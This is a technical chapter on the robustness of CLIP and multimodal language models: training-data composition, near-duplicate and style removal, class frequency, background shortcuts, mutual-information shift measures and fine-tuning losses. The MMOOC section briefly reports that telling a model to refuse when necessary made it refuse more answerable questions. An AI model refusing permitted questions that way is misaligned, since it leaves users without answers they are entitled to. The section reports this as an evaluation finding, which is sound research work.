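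The team then ran the reverse experiment, keeping the web images but removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP's method does produce a robust model. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. CLIP's method scored 37.9% and 19.9% on the same data, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

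The remaining candidates did no better:

- **Prompts.** In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, by about as much as if the team had mixed in random guesses.
- **Contrastive loss.** Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images had little or no effective robustness.
- **Amount of data.** Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

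Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution (the kinds of image in the data) accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers collect varied images without paying anyone to label them. But the controlled comparisons used only two image collections, so they could not establish which property of the web data was responsible.

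Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six sources of training data: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, Shutterstock and two collections from the wider web. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million images from each. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the source made almost no difference to effective robustness.

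A model trained on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images did not change this. More data can still raise plain accuracy, but a larger and more mixed pretraining set is not necessarily better for a particular shift. A team choosing between pretrained models should therefore test each of them on data like its own.

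In the same experiments, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of two models trained on separate sources. The averaged predictions had about the same effective robustness as one model trained on both. A team can therefore estimate how an extra source would change effective robustness without training a new model on the combined data.

### Removing similar images and removing a whole style

CLIP may do well on sketches simply because it trained on sketches. Two retraining experiments tested this and gave seemingly opposite results.

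*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* removes training images that are too similar to the test images. The researchers started with LAION-200M plus ImageNet's training set, 201 million images in all. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using cosine similarity between CLIP image vectors. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image. The remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's training set is.

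This removed 8.3 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A conventional ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on these sketches, so CLIP's lead over such a model fell from about 36 points to about 31. Removing the images that were too similar to any of six test sets gave an accuracy of 44.1% on the sketches.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole style instead. They used their classifiers to select 57 million LAION images that were very likely photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million that were very likely renditions (LAION-Rendition). They trained one CLIP model on the photographs alone and another on a set of the same size in which renditions replaced 13 million of the photographs.

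| Training data, 57 million images each | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The figures are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The photographs-only model still did far better than chance on renditions, so some of what it learned carries over to other styles. The 17.8% may slightly overstate this, because the team set the photograph classifier to be right 98% of the time, which would leave about a million images in LAION-Natural that are not plain photographs.

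Both results can be right because the experiments removed different images. Suppose the test image is a pencil sketch of a cow. The first experiment deletes other sketches that look very much like it, most of them probably of cows. It leaves less similar cow sketches, sketches of horses, and many paintings and cartoons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the training set left by the six-test-set removal and found that at least 6.4% of it, or 11 million images, were still renditions. A model trained on this set can still learn how drawings differ from photographs, and it can probably combine this with what it learns about cows from photographs. A model trained only on LAION-Natural has almost no drawings to learn from.

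CLIP's robustness to sketches therefore depends on training on many drawings, but not on drawings very close to the test images. A search for near duplicates can thus find almost nothing even in a domain that the pretraining data covers well. A modest number of examples may be enough for a model to learn a style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

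CLIP's developers searched its training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwritten digits. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, but it did well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the web.

All these results concern CLIP models from 2021 to 2024, and most of the retrained ones were small. The relative loss from removing renditions was stable between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect it to hold at larger scales, but this is an extrapolation. Models trained on billions of images have probably seen more styles, and more examples of each. A domain that was missing from one model's data may be common in its successor's, so the check is worth repeating for every new model.

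### What the frequency of a class predicts

A class can be rare in the pretraining data even if its style is common. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five pretraining datasets. The concepts included the class names of 17 classification datasets. For the ten CLIP models that they tested, average zero-shot accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

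$$\text{acc}(c) \approx a + b \log_{10} f(c)$$

Here $f(c)$ is the number of pretraining examples in which both the image and the caption contain concept $c$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in $f(c)$ adds $b$ points, so gaining $\Delta$ points requires $10^{\Delta/b}$ times as many such examples.

As an illustration, assume that $b$ is 10 points and that a class with 1,000 examples has 50% accuracy. Both values are invented.

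| Pretraining examples of the class | Predicted accuracy | Extra examples needed for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

Suppose a shop sells an unusual tool that appears 100 times in the pretraining data and a hammer that appears 100,000 times. The formula predicts 40% accuracy for the tool and 70% for the hammer, even if the shop's photographs of both are equally clear. A larger web dataset may not help the tool much, because doubling the number of pictures of everything raises the predicted accuracy for each product by only 3 points.

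The line describes averages over many concepts, so we cannot infer the accuracy of any one class from it. It also cannot rise indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and some of the plots dip slightly for the most frequent concepts. The formula describes pretraining on noisy web data, and adapting the model on a few clean, labelled photographs of the tool could be much more efficient.

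Frequent concepts are also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, and this similarity alone could have produced the pattern. Udandarao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a model trained on LAION-200M after removing the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million pairs of computer-generated images and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

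More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. To test such classes directly, the team built "Let It Wag!", a set of 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Part of this drop may come from the difficulty of telling similar species apart. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, among which each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare classes.

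### Running the check on public pretraining data

If the pretraining dataset is public, as LAION is, we first look for near duplicates of the test images. We run an image encoder over both sets and find the closest pretraining image for each test image. We then inspect pairs at several levels of similarity to choose a threshold. It is safer to use a different encoder from the model being tested, because that model may also give poor matches for images it represents poorly. In the study that removed similar images, a search with CLIP vectors and a strict threshold found near duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. The same search in ImageNet's training set found them for only 0.04%.

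We should then report accuracy with and without the matched images. Grouping the remaining test images by their similarity to the closest pretraining image also helps. In the same study, CLIP was right on about 35% of the test sketches with the least similar neighbours and on up to 69% of those with near duplicates. Some of this difference may arise because common, simple drawings are easier to recognise and more likely to have close neighbours. If the intended use involves images with few close neighbours, accuracy on the least similar group is a better guide than the average.

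In a federation, the server cannot inspect the clients' test images. Each client can instead download the vectors of the pretraining images, run the search itself and return only the number of matches and the accuracies. The vectors for 400 million images, with 512 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, take up about 410 gigabytes. This is feasible for a hospital, but a phone would need a much smaller sample of the vectors, which would miss most of the near duplicates.

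Styles need a separate count. Labelling a random sample by hand works for common styles but cannot show that a style is absent. If none of 3,000 sampled images is an X-ray, the true share could still be about 0.1%, or 400,000 images in a dataset of 400 million. For rarer styles, we can search the captions for words such as "X-ray", search for images similar to a few examples, or train a style classifier and run it over the whole dataset. A classifier's count depends on how strict it is. With their default setting, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted 13.9% renditions in LAION-200M, nearly twice the lower bound from their strict setting, so it is best to report a range.

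The same classifier should also be run on the test data, because at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and in several domains of DomainNet turned out to have the opposite style, such as photographs among the paintings. These mistakes matter most for a model that is weak on the new style. The model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on the original rendition sets but 17.8% on the cleaned versions.

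To count the examples of each class, we search the captions for its name and synonyms, then check which of the matching images contain the object. Udandarao and colleagues checked the images with an automatic tagging model and counted only examples where the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. Captions alone can be misleading, because in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, the caption and image shared none of the studied concepts. Synonyms are especially important with many clients, because one shop's internal name for a product may never appear on the web even though the product is common there under another name.

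Finally, we can test on images that were made, not just posted online, after the pretraining data were collected. The model cannot have trained on copies of them, which is why CLIP's developers found no overlap with ObjectNet. But new images can still be in a familiar style, such as sketches, so we need the counts to tell whether the style and the classes are unfamiliar.

For a multimodal language model such as LLaVA, this check needs to cover each stage of training, because the model could have seen a domain during the image encoder's pretraining or during a later stage.

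### When the pretraining data are secret

When a model's pretraining data is secret, as with OpenAI's CLIP, we can still search a public dataset that probably overlaps with it. Wang, Jia and colleagues used YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr images that CLIP's developers had drawn on for part of their data. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell after they removed test images that closely matched images in this collection. They suggest that overlap had raised the original score, but the removed images may simply have been easier. To check, we can test a model that never trained on the public collection on both versions of the test set. If its accuracy falls just as much, overlap is probably not the reason.

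Public data are more reliable for estimating which classes are rare. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four public datasets correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, although the datasets differed greatly in size and collection method. A class that is rare in LAION is therefore probably rare in other web data. This does not help if the developer bought a private collection of, say, medical scans.

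If the weights are available, the model's internal features provide another clue. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, ran ImageNet's test images through the image encoders of many models and looked for features with unusually large values. For an image vector $h$ with $d$ components, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they computed the kurtosis

$$K = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

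and averaged it over the images. The value is about 3 if the components follow a normal distribution and much higher if a few of them are extreme. Most of the robust CLIP models had values far above 3. Models trained only on ImageNet, with labels or with captions, stayed close to 3. A high value is therefore a sign that a model is robust to the usual ImageNet shifts, but it cannot tell us whether the model has seen a particular hospital's scans.

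When the pretraining data is secret, we can search a public web collection for images similar to those in the test domain. If we find thousands, the model has probably seen the domain. If we find none, the domain may still be in the secret data, so it is more accurate to call it "held out from adaptation" than "unseen".

When the pretraining data is secret, the strongest test uses images that have never left their owner, such as scans from a hospital's own archive. Clients in a federation often have such images, which researchers who rely on public benchmarks lack. The hospital can then rule out that the model has seen copies of its scans, although the model may still have learned from similar ones in published articles.

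## Finding where the pretrained model fails

A model can fail on a class even if its pretraining data contained thousands of examples of it. If most of the cows it saw stood on grass, it may have learned to identify cows partly by the grass, which makes a cow on a beach harder to recognise. The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Teams should look for shortcuts before they adapt the model, because afterwards they cannot tell whether an error comes from pretraining, the adaptation data or a shortcut specific to one client's data.

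### How image-text training creates shortcuts

A model can lower its contrastive loss by using anything in an image that helps it pick the right caption from the batch. Suppose that 2% of the images in a batch of 32,768 show a pasture. A model that recognises pastures and matches them to the captions that usually go with them narrows the choice to about 655 captions. If it gives each of these the same probability, its loss on such an image falls from ln 32,768 ≈ 10.4 to ln 655 ≈ 6.5, without it recognising any cows. To reduce the loss further, it has to tell cows from sheep and tractors, but it can still use the grass as well. Relying on the grass raises the loss only on images that break the pattern, such as cows on sand or empty meadows, and these are much rarer.

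Captions create other shortcuts because words are ambiguous. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for these inside CLIP's image encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary (here 64 out of 30,000). A component typically stands for one visual pattern. For a component $j$ with activation $a_j$, they estimated how much the similarity $y$ between an image and a text would fall without it:

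$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Components with a high $R_j$ whose pattern does not fit the expected concepts are suspicious, and the team found hundreds of surprising ones. Many came from words with several meanings, writing in the image, dataset artefacts, or compound nouns. For example, the text "cabbage butterfly" can match a picture of a cabbage with no butterfly in it. Larger models had the same problems.

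Dreyer and colleagues also found that classifying with class texts was more robust to dataset-specific shortcuts than training a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. In a skin-lesion task, such a classifier relied on background features. Adaptation can therefore introduce new shortcuts, so teams should repeat any shortcut test afterwards.

### CounterAnimal and the dispute over backgrounds

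CounterAnimal, from the paper *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tests whether models rely on backgrounds. It uses wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, covering 45 of ImageNet's animal classes. The photographs are split into animals on common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and animals on uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. Models consistently do better on the common backgrounds. The gap is 15.0 points for OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-L/14 image encoder (a large transformer that cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide).

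Removing the backgrounds narrows the gap but does not close it, so the photographs with uncommon backgrounds must also be harder for other reasons. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each object, to paint everything except the animal grey. They then cropped each picture to the animal and enlarged it. The gap shrank to 8.5 points.

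The remaining 6.5 points may not all be due to the background either, because cropping also made small animals larger. The team used the true label to decide which object was the animal, but this mattered little, since a version that did not use the label left a gap of 8.8 points.

They also tested AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels, so this result is weaker evidence about how much of the gap remains once the background is removed.

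Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, make a different objection. They point out that CounterAnimal's two parts depend on CLIP's own accuracy, so the gap is partly built in for CLIP models, much as ImageNet-A was hard for ResNet-50 by design. They also asked which part of the image led to each mistake, using a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16:

1. They grouped image patches with similar vectors into clusters.
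2. They hid one cluster at a time from the rest of the network and recorded how much the similarity to the predicted class fell.
3. They compared the important regions with the object's outline. If the evidence lay mainly outside the object, they called the mistake background-driven.
4. For the other mistakes, they had GPT-4o judge whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

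The model misclassified 32.1% of the images with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. Confusion between similar classes accounted for 60.4% of mistakes overall, while background-driven mistakes made up 6.2% of mistakes on common backgrounds and 7.3% on uncommon ones. Background-driven mistakes therefore affected 2.0% of all images with common backgrounds and 3.4% of those with uncommon ones. By this count, they account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, far less than the 6.5 of 15.0 points estimated by removing the background.

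The two studies used different models, but they probably disagree mainly because they counted different things. In the cow example from the first section, a 0.03 drop in similarity to the cow text was enough to change the answer to "horse". Suppose the drop occurs because the cow stands on sand instead of grass. All the model's evidence for a horse still comes from the animal, so Agarwal and colleagues would attribute the error to similar classes, even though the missing grass caused it. Their method detects an unusual background only when it misleads the model, and misses cases like this one, where the background just fails to help.

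To separate the possible causes, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 further versions of each, changing the object size, viewpoint, orientation, position or crop, for a total of 396,000 images. The table gives the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Each row below the first adds one change to the images with new backgrounds.

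| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven share of mistakes | Similar-class share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| Mirrored | 52.3% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% | 45.1% |
| Upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| New size | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

A new viewpoint or size halved the accuracy. Only the change in size also doubled the share of mistakes due to the background, probably because the background fills more of the image when the object is small. The best of the 18 models tested, a ViT-H trained on the filtered dataset DFN-5B, fell from 65.2% to 36.7% with a new viewpoint and to 39.3% with a new size.

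In COVAR, however, changing only the background lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs, which suggests that backgrounds can still matter. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. Part of this loss may come from the editing, which can distort an object or make a scene look artificial. Still, CounterAnimal's gap is best treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of its backgrounds. Keeping the object the same and changing what surrounds it is a better way to measure that effect.

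### What 194 public models show

One might hope to avoid these failures by choosing a larger model. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public contrastive models with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. The models came from 16 families and 24 training datasets, and the team adapted none of them. They used three tests:

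- **ImageNet** measures ordinary accuracy.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other colours. Gender is the shortcut, because few of the men are blond.
- **UrbanCars** asks whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Its makers pasted each car onto an urban or rural background and added an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are two shortcuts at once.

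For CelebA and UrbanCars, the team reported worst-group accuracy. CelebA has four groups (2 × 2) and UrbanCars has eight (2 × 2 × 2), because each additional two-way shortcut doubles the number. One of the hardest groups is pickups on city streets next to traffic lights.

They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank by size and its rank by accuracy, and there are no ties among the $n$ models,

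$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five models, from smallest to largest, rank 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 by accuracy, where 5 is the most accurate. The squared differences between the size and accuracy ranks add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and a value near 0 means knowing one ranking barely helps to predict the other.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
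|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models tended to score higher on ImageNet but not on the worst group of UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% on that group, respectively. Choosing a model by its ImageNet accuracy could therefore select one that performs badly if the intended use involves several shortcuts.

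The results for separate groups suggest a reason. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on UrbanCars images where the background and the added object both fit the car, but at only 0.16 where both contradicted it. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy almost equally in the two groups, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context is right.

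Correlations across public models are useful for choosing among those models, but they cannot establish what causes robustness. Newer models tend to be larger and to have better training data, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate. The models are also not independent, since many share a design or a dataset. The team therefore also compared models with the same family, data, resolution and patch size that differed only in the size of the image encoder and its matching text encoder. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars.

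Larger models seem to have no reliable advantage on this test, but the average loss does not mean that size itself is harmful. The larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13. In one series trained on the same data, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. The average loss comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whose nine comparisons average −14.9 points. The other 17 average +1.5.

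The wording of the class texts also affects the results. On UrbanCars, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when 80 text templates replaced the original few. Worst-group accuracy can also be low without a shortcut. If the text for country cars lies slightly closer to every image, accuracy will be low for all groups of urban cars, whatever the background. To rule this out, we can compare groups within one class, such as sedans on city streets and sedans on country roads.

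Sarridis and colleagues recommend training on curated data, from which developers have filtered out poor image-text pairs. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered. They go too far in attributing the 25-point gap to curation alone, because DFNDR-2B also underwent dataset reinforcement, and the models trained on the two datasets differ in design.

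DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because they come from the same source, with and without filtering respectively. Both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered version scored 81.1% and the unfiltered version 52.7%. Curated data thus seem to help with a single shortcut, while the evidence for several shortcuts at once is mixed.

Smaller image patches may also help. In seven matched pairs, moving from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered scores by an average of 6.8 points on UrbanCars, although it raised them by 1.6 on CelebA. The UrbanCars result agrees with one from COVAR. When object size changed, background-driven mistakes made up 50.7% of all mistakes for a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% for one with 16-pixel patches trained on the same data. Larger patches probably blur small objects into their surroundings.

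### Measuring shift in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers in free text, so there is often no simple accuracy to compare across groups. Researchers commonly use the win rate instead, which is the share of questions on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Oh and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. It builds on mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

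$$I(P_{XY}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}\right]$$

Here $X$ is the input, made up of an image $X_v$ and a text $X_t$, and $Y$ is the answer. Some subjects have more varied answers than others, so mutual information alone is not comparable between, say, holiday photographs and medical scans. Effective mutual information (EMI) therefore subtracts the value for the correct answers from the value for the model's answers:

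$$\text{EMI}(P_{XY}; \theta) = I(P_X \otimes P_\theta) - I(P_{XY})$$

The symbol $P_X \otimes P_\theta$ stands for the inputs paired with the answers that a model with weights $\theta$ gives them. The idea resembles effective robustness, which also subtracts what one would expect from the data.

Suppose that a yes/no question has a clear answer for every image, and that half the answers are "yes". The correct answers then carry 1 bit of information about the images. A model that is right 90% of the time for both answers carries 0.53 bits, so its EMI is −0.47. If it is right only 75% of the time on images from a new source, it carries 0.19 bits there, and its EMI is −0.81. The difference between the two distributions (EMID) measures how much the shift has cost:

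$$\text{EMID} = \text{EMI}(P_{XY}; \theta) - \text{EMI}(Q_{XY}; \theta) = -0.47 - (-0.81) = 0.34 \text{ bits}$$

$P$ is the familiar distribution and $Q$ the new one. Oh and colleagues prove an upper bound on this difference that has separate terms for images and text:

$$\text{EMID} \leq \hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D(P_{X_v} \| Q_{X_v})} + \sqrt{D(P_{X_t} \| Q_{X_t})}\right) + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

$D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. $\hat{H}$ is the largest value, over all inputs, of the uncertainty in the correct answer plus the uncertainty in the model's answer. $\Delta$ measures how far the model's overall mix of answers is from the correct mix, on both distributions together. If a team's new data have similar questions but very different images, the image term will be much larger than the text term. This suggests that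 the team should collect more varied images before it rewrites or translates its questions.

This version of the bound assumes no change in which images go with a given text, which texts go with a given image, or which answers go with a given input. Taken strictly, these assumptions exclude a purely visual shift, because if each text is equally common in both distributions and comes with the same mix of images, the overall mix of images must also be the same. Oh and colleagues also prove a general bound without these assumptions. It adds terms for changes in how images and texts pair up and in the correct answers, which makes it more realistic but harder to estimate.

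The bound can be too high to serve as a guarantee. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the last term alone is 2.5, more than any difference possible in the yes/no example. EMI also does not measure whether answers are correct. If a model always swaps "yes" and "no", its answers still carry a full bit of information and its EMI is 0, the same as a perfect model's. The proof that links EMI to judges' preferences avoids this problem by assuming that the model's answers are close to the correct ones.

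EMI is therefore more useful for ranking shifts than for predicting exact losses. Oh and colleagues tested four LLaVA models on 34 artificial shifts, such as blur, frost and typing errors, and on 27 natural ones, which combined more unusual images with questions in six other languages. EMI correlated with the win rate at 0.65 to 0.79 on the artificial shifts and at 0.46 to 0.72 on the natural ones. The estimated difference correlated with the estimated bound at 0.75 on the artificial shifts and 0.57 on the natural ones. None of these shifts involved shortcuts, which the team lists as a limitation, so EMI cannot replace comparing groups.

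### Unusual objects and unanswerable questions

For OODBench, Lin and colleagues collected images in which common objects are hard to recognise, either because they have little to do with the main scene or because they appear in an unusual form. They used several contrastive models to score how well each object's name fits the image. Objects with an unexpectedly low score or rank from every model went into the hard set, and those with one from only some models went into the simple set. People then checked the results. The benchmark has about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard yes/no items, and further questions test counting and logical reasoning about the same kind of object.

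Lin and colleagues tested ten models and found clearly lower accuracy than on ordinary images, for both open and closed models. The benchmark's images were selected using contrastive models, so it may be especially hard for multimodal language models with a similar image encoder, such as LLaVA. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses, but accuracy on it does not estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

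A multimodal language model can also take a shortcut by relying on the question's wording instead of the image. Asking what colour the dog's collar is implies that there is a dog, and a model may answer "red" even if the image shows no dog. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions. A model should decline to answer some of the questions, for example because they assume something false or depend on something outside the frame. Others contain a misleading remark or an unanswerable part, but the model should still answer what it can. The questions are yes/no, multiple-choice or open-ended.

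The score for answerable questions is the average of accuracy and a rating of the answer's reasoning. For unanswerable questions, it is the average of the refusal rate and a rating of the reasons given. Zhu and colleagues tested 18 models, and the table gives the results of seven of them on open-ended questions. Each type of question counts equally in the averages.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
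|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 47 |
| o1 | 71 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 27 |

Most models were better at answering than at declining, and their ranking did not follow size or general ability. Some low scores are suspicious. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored no better than the much older LLaVA-1.5 on answerable open-ended questions, yet it averaged 81 on answerable yes/no questions. The format or length of its open-ended answers may have affected the scoring, so a team should read a sample of answers before rejecting a model for a low score.

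The way Zhu and colleagues made the questions could also favour some of the models. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen3.5-122B helped to write them, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 filtered them, and all four models then took the test. The team kept a generated question only if the three filtering models agreed on whether it could be answered. GPT-4o and o1 still scored only around 50 on the unanswerable ones. It seems to be easier for a model to recognise that a question has no answer, when asked directly, than to decline to answer it.

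GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models tested, served only as judges, alongside DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MMOOC's scores therefore don't show how these two newer models would perform. A team that plans to use either one should run the test itself, preferably with the prompt it will use in practice. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse when necessary improved its results on unanswerable questions but made it refuse more of the answerable ones. Asking it to reason step by step gave a better balance.

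### A short test routine

Before adapting a model, a team can check it for shortcuts as follows.

1. **List the suspected shortcuts.** Look through the model's mistakes and ask what usually appears together with each class: a background, another object, writing, a camera type or a phrase in the question. For cows, horses and camels, the obvious suspect is the ground.

2. **Group the test images by class and shortcut.** Three animals on grass or sand make six groups. With 100 images in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy can easily be off by 8 points in either direction, so smaller groups are of limited use. In a federation, each client can sort its own images and return only the number of images and correct answers per group. The server can then add these up.

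3. **Compare the worst group with the average.** Then compare groups within the same class. If the model recognises 95% of cows on grass and 60% of cows on sand, the ground may be a shortcut. If it recognises 60% of both, it has a general problem with cows or with the text that describes them. Repeat the test with several class texts, because the worst group may change.

4. **Change one factor at a time.** Cows on sand may also be smaller in the picture or seen from an unusual angle. Take 100 photographs of cows on grass, replace the grass with sand and leave the animals alone. Suppose that 18 answers change from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The model has lost 14 points, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

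5. **Check the editing itself.** Replace the grass with different grass in the same photographs. If this also costs 14 points, the editing is the problem and not the sand.

6. **Repeat for size and viewpoint, then combine the worst factors.** A small cow on sand may be much harder than either change alone would suggest, as COVAR's results on object size indicate.

For a multimodal language model, the same approach works with the question. An evaluator can keep the image and add a false remark, translate the question, or ask about an object that is not in the image. Asking the question without the image also helps. If the model still answers correctly much more often than chance, it can infer the answer from the wording, and the test does not measure how well it uses the image.

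## Adapting the model on pooled data without losing robustness

Fine-tuning a vision-language model often makes it less accurate on unfamiliar data, even when all the training data are in one place. The loss with pooled data cannot come from differences between clients or from averaging their updates. It will probably occur in federated training too, so it makes sense to understand the pooled case first.

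### What fine-tuning gains and loses

In *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on five ImageNet variants. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.33% to 81.47%, but average accuracy on the variants fell from 58.32% to 53.83%.

The loss was uneven. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on ImageNetV2 but fell by 12.3 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R and by 13.0 points on ImageNet-A. A team that tests only on images like its training data would see only the improvement.

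Fine-tuning also affects more than accuracy. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models without fine-tuning with 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The fine-tuned models relied less on an object's shape and were less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. They did better on partly visible objects but worse on objects with unusual textures.

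### How the encoder's features change

The mathematics is easiest for an encoder that just multiplies an image $x$ by a matrix $W$. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, analysed this case with a frozen text encoder and a simplified contrastive loss. Each training step changes $W$ only along directions in which the training images vary, so fine-tuning ends at

$$W_{FT} = W_0(I - P) + YX^\top(XX^\top)^+.$$

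Here $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix, the columns of $X$ are the training images, and $Y$ contains the outputs that the new task requires. The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions that the training images cover, and $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse. The first term keeps the pretrained behaviour in all directions that the images do not cover, and the second replaces it completely in the rest.

Suppose an image has only two components, photographic texture and drawn lines. A photograph of a cow is (1, 0), a sketch of one is (0, 1), and the pretrained encoder $W_0 = (1, 1)$ gives both the value 1. Fine-tuning on photographs then changes the encoder to (3, 1), which raises the photograph's value to 3. The sketch's value is still 1, but the classifier has learned to associate cows with values near 3, so it may now misclassify the sketch.

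Real sketches share some directions with photographs, so fine-tuning changes part of their representation and leaves the rest alone. Real encoders are also not linear, so the formula is only a guide, but several experiments point the same way:

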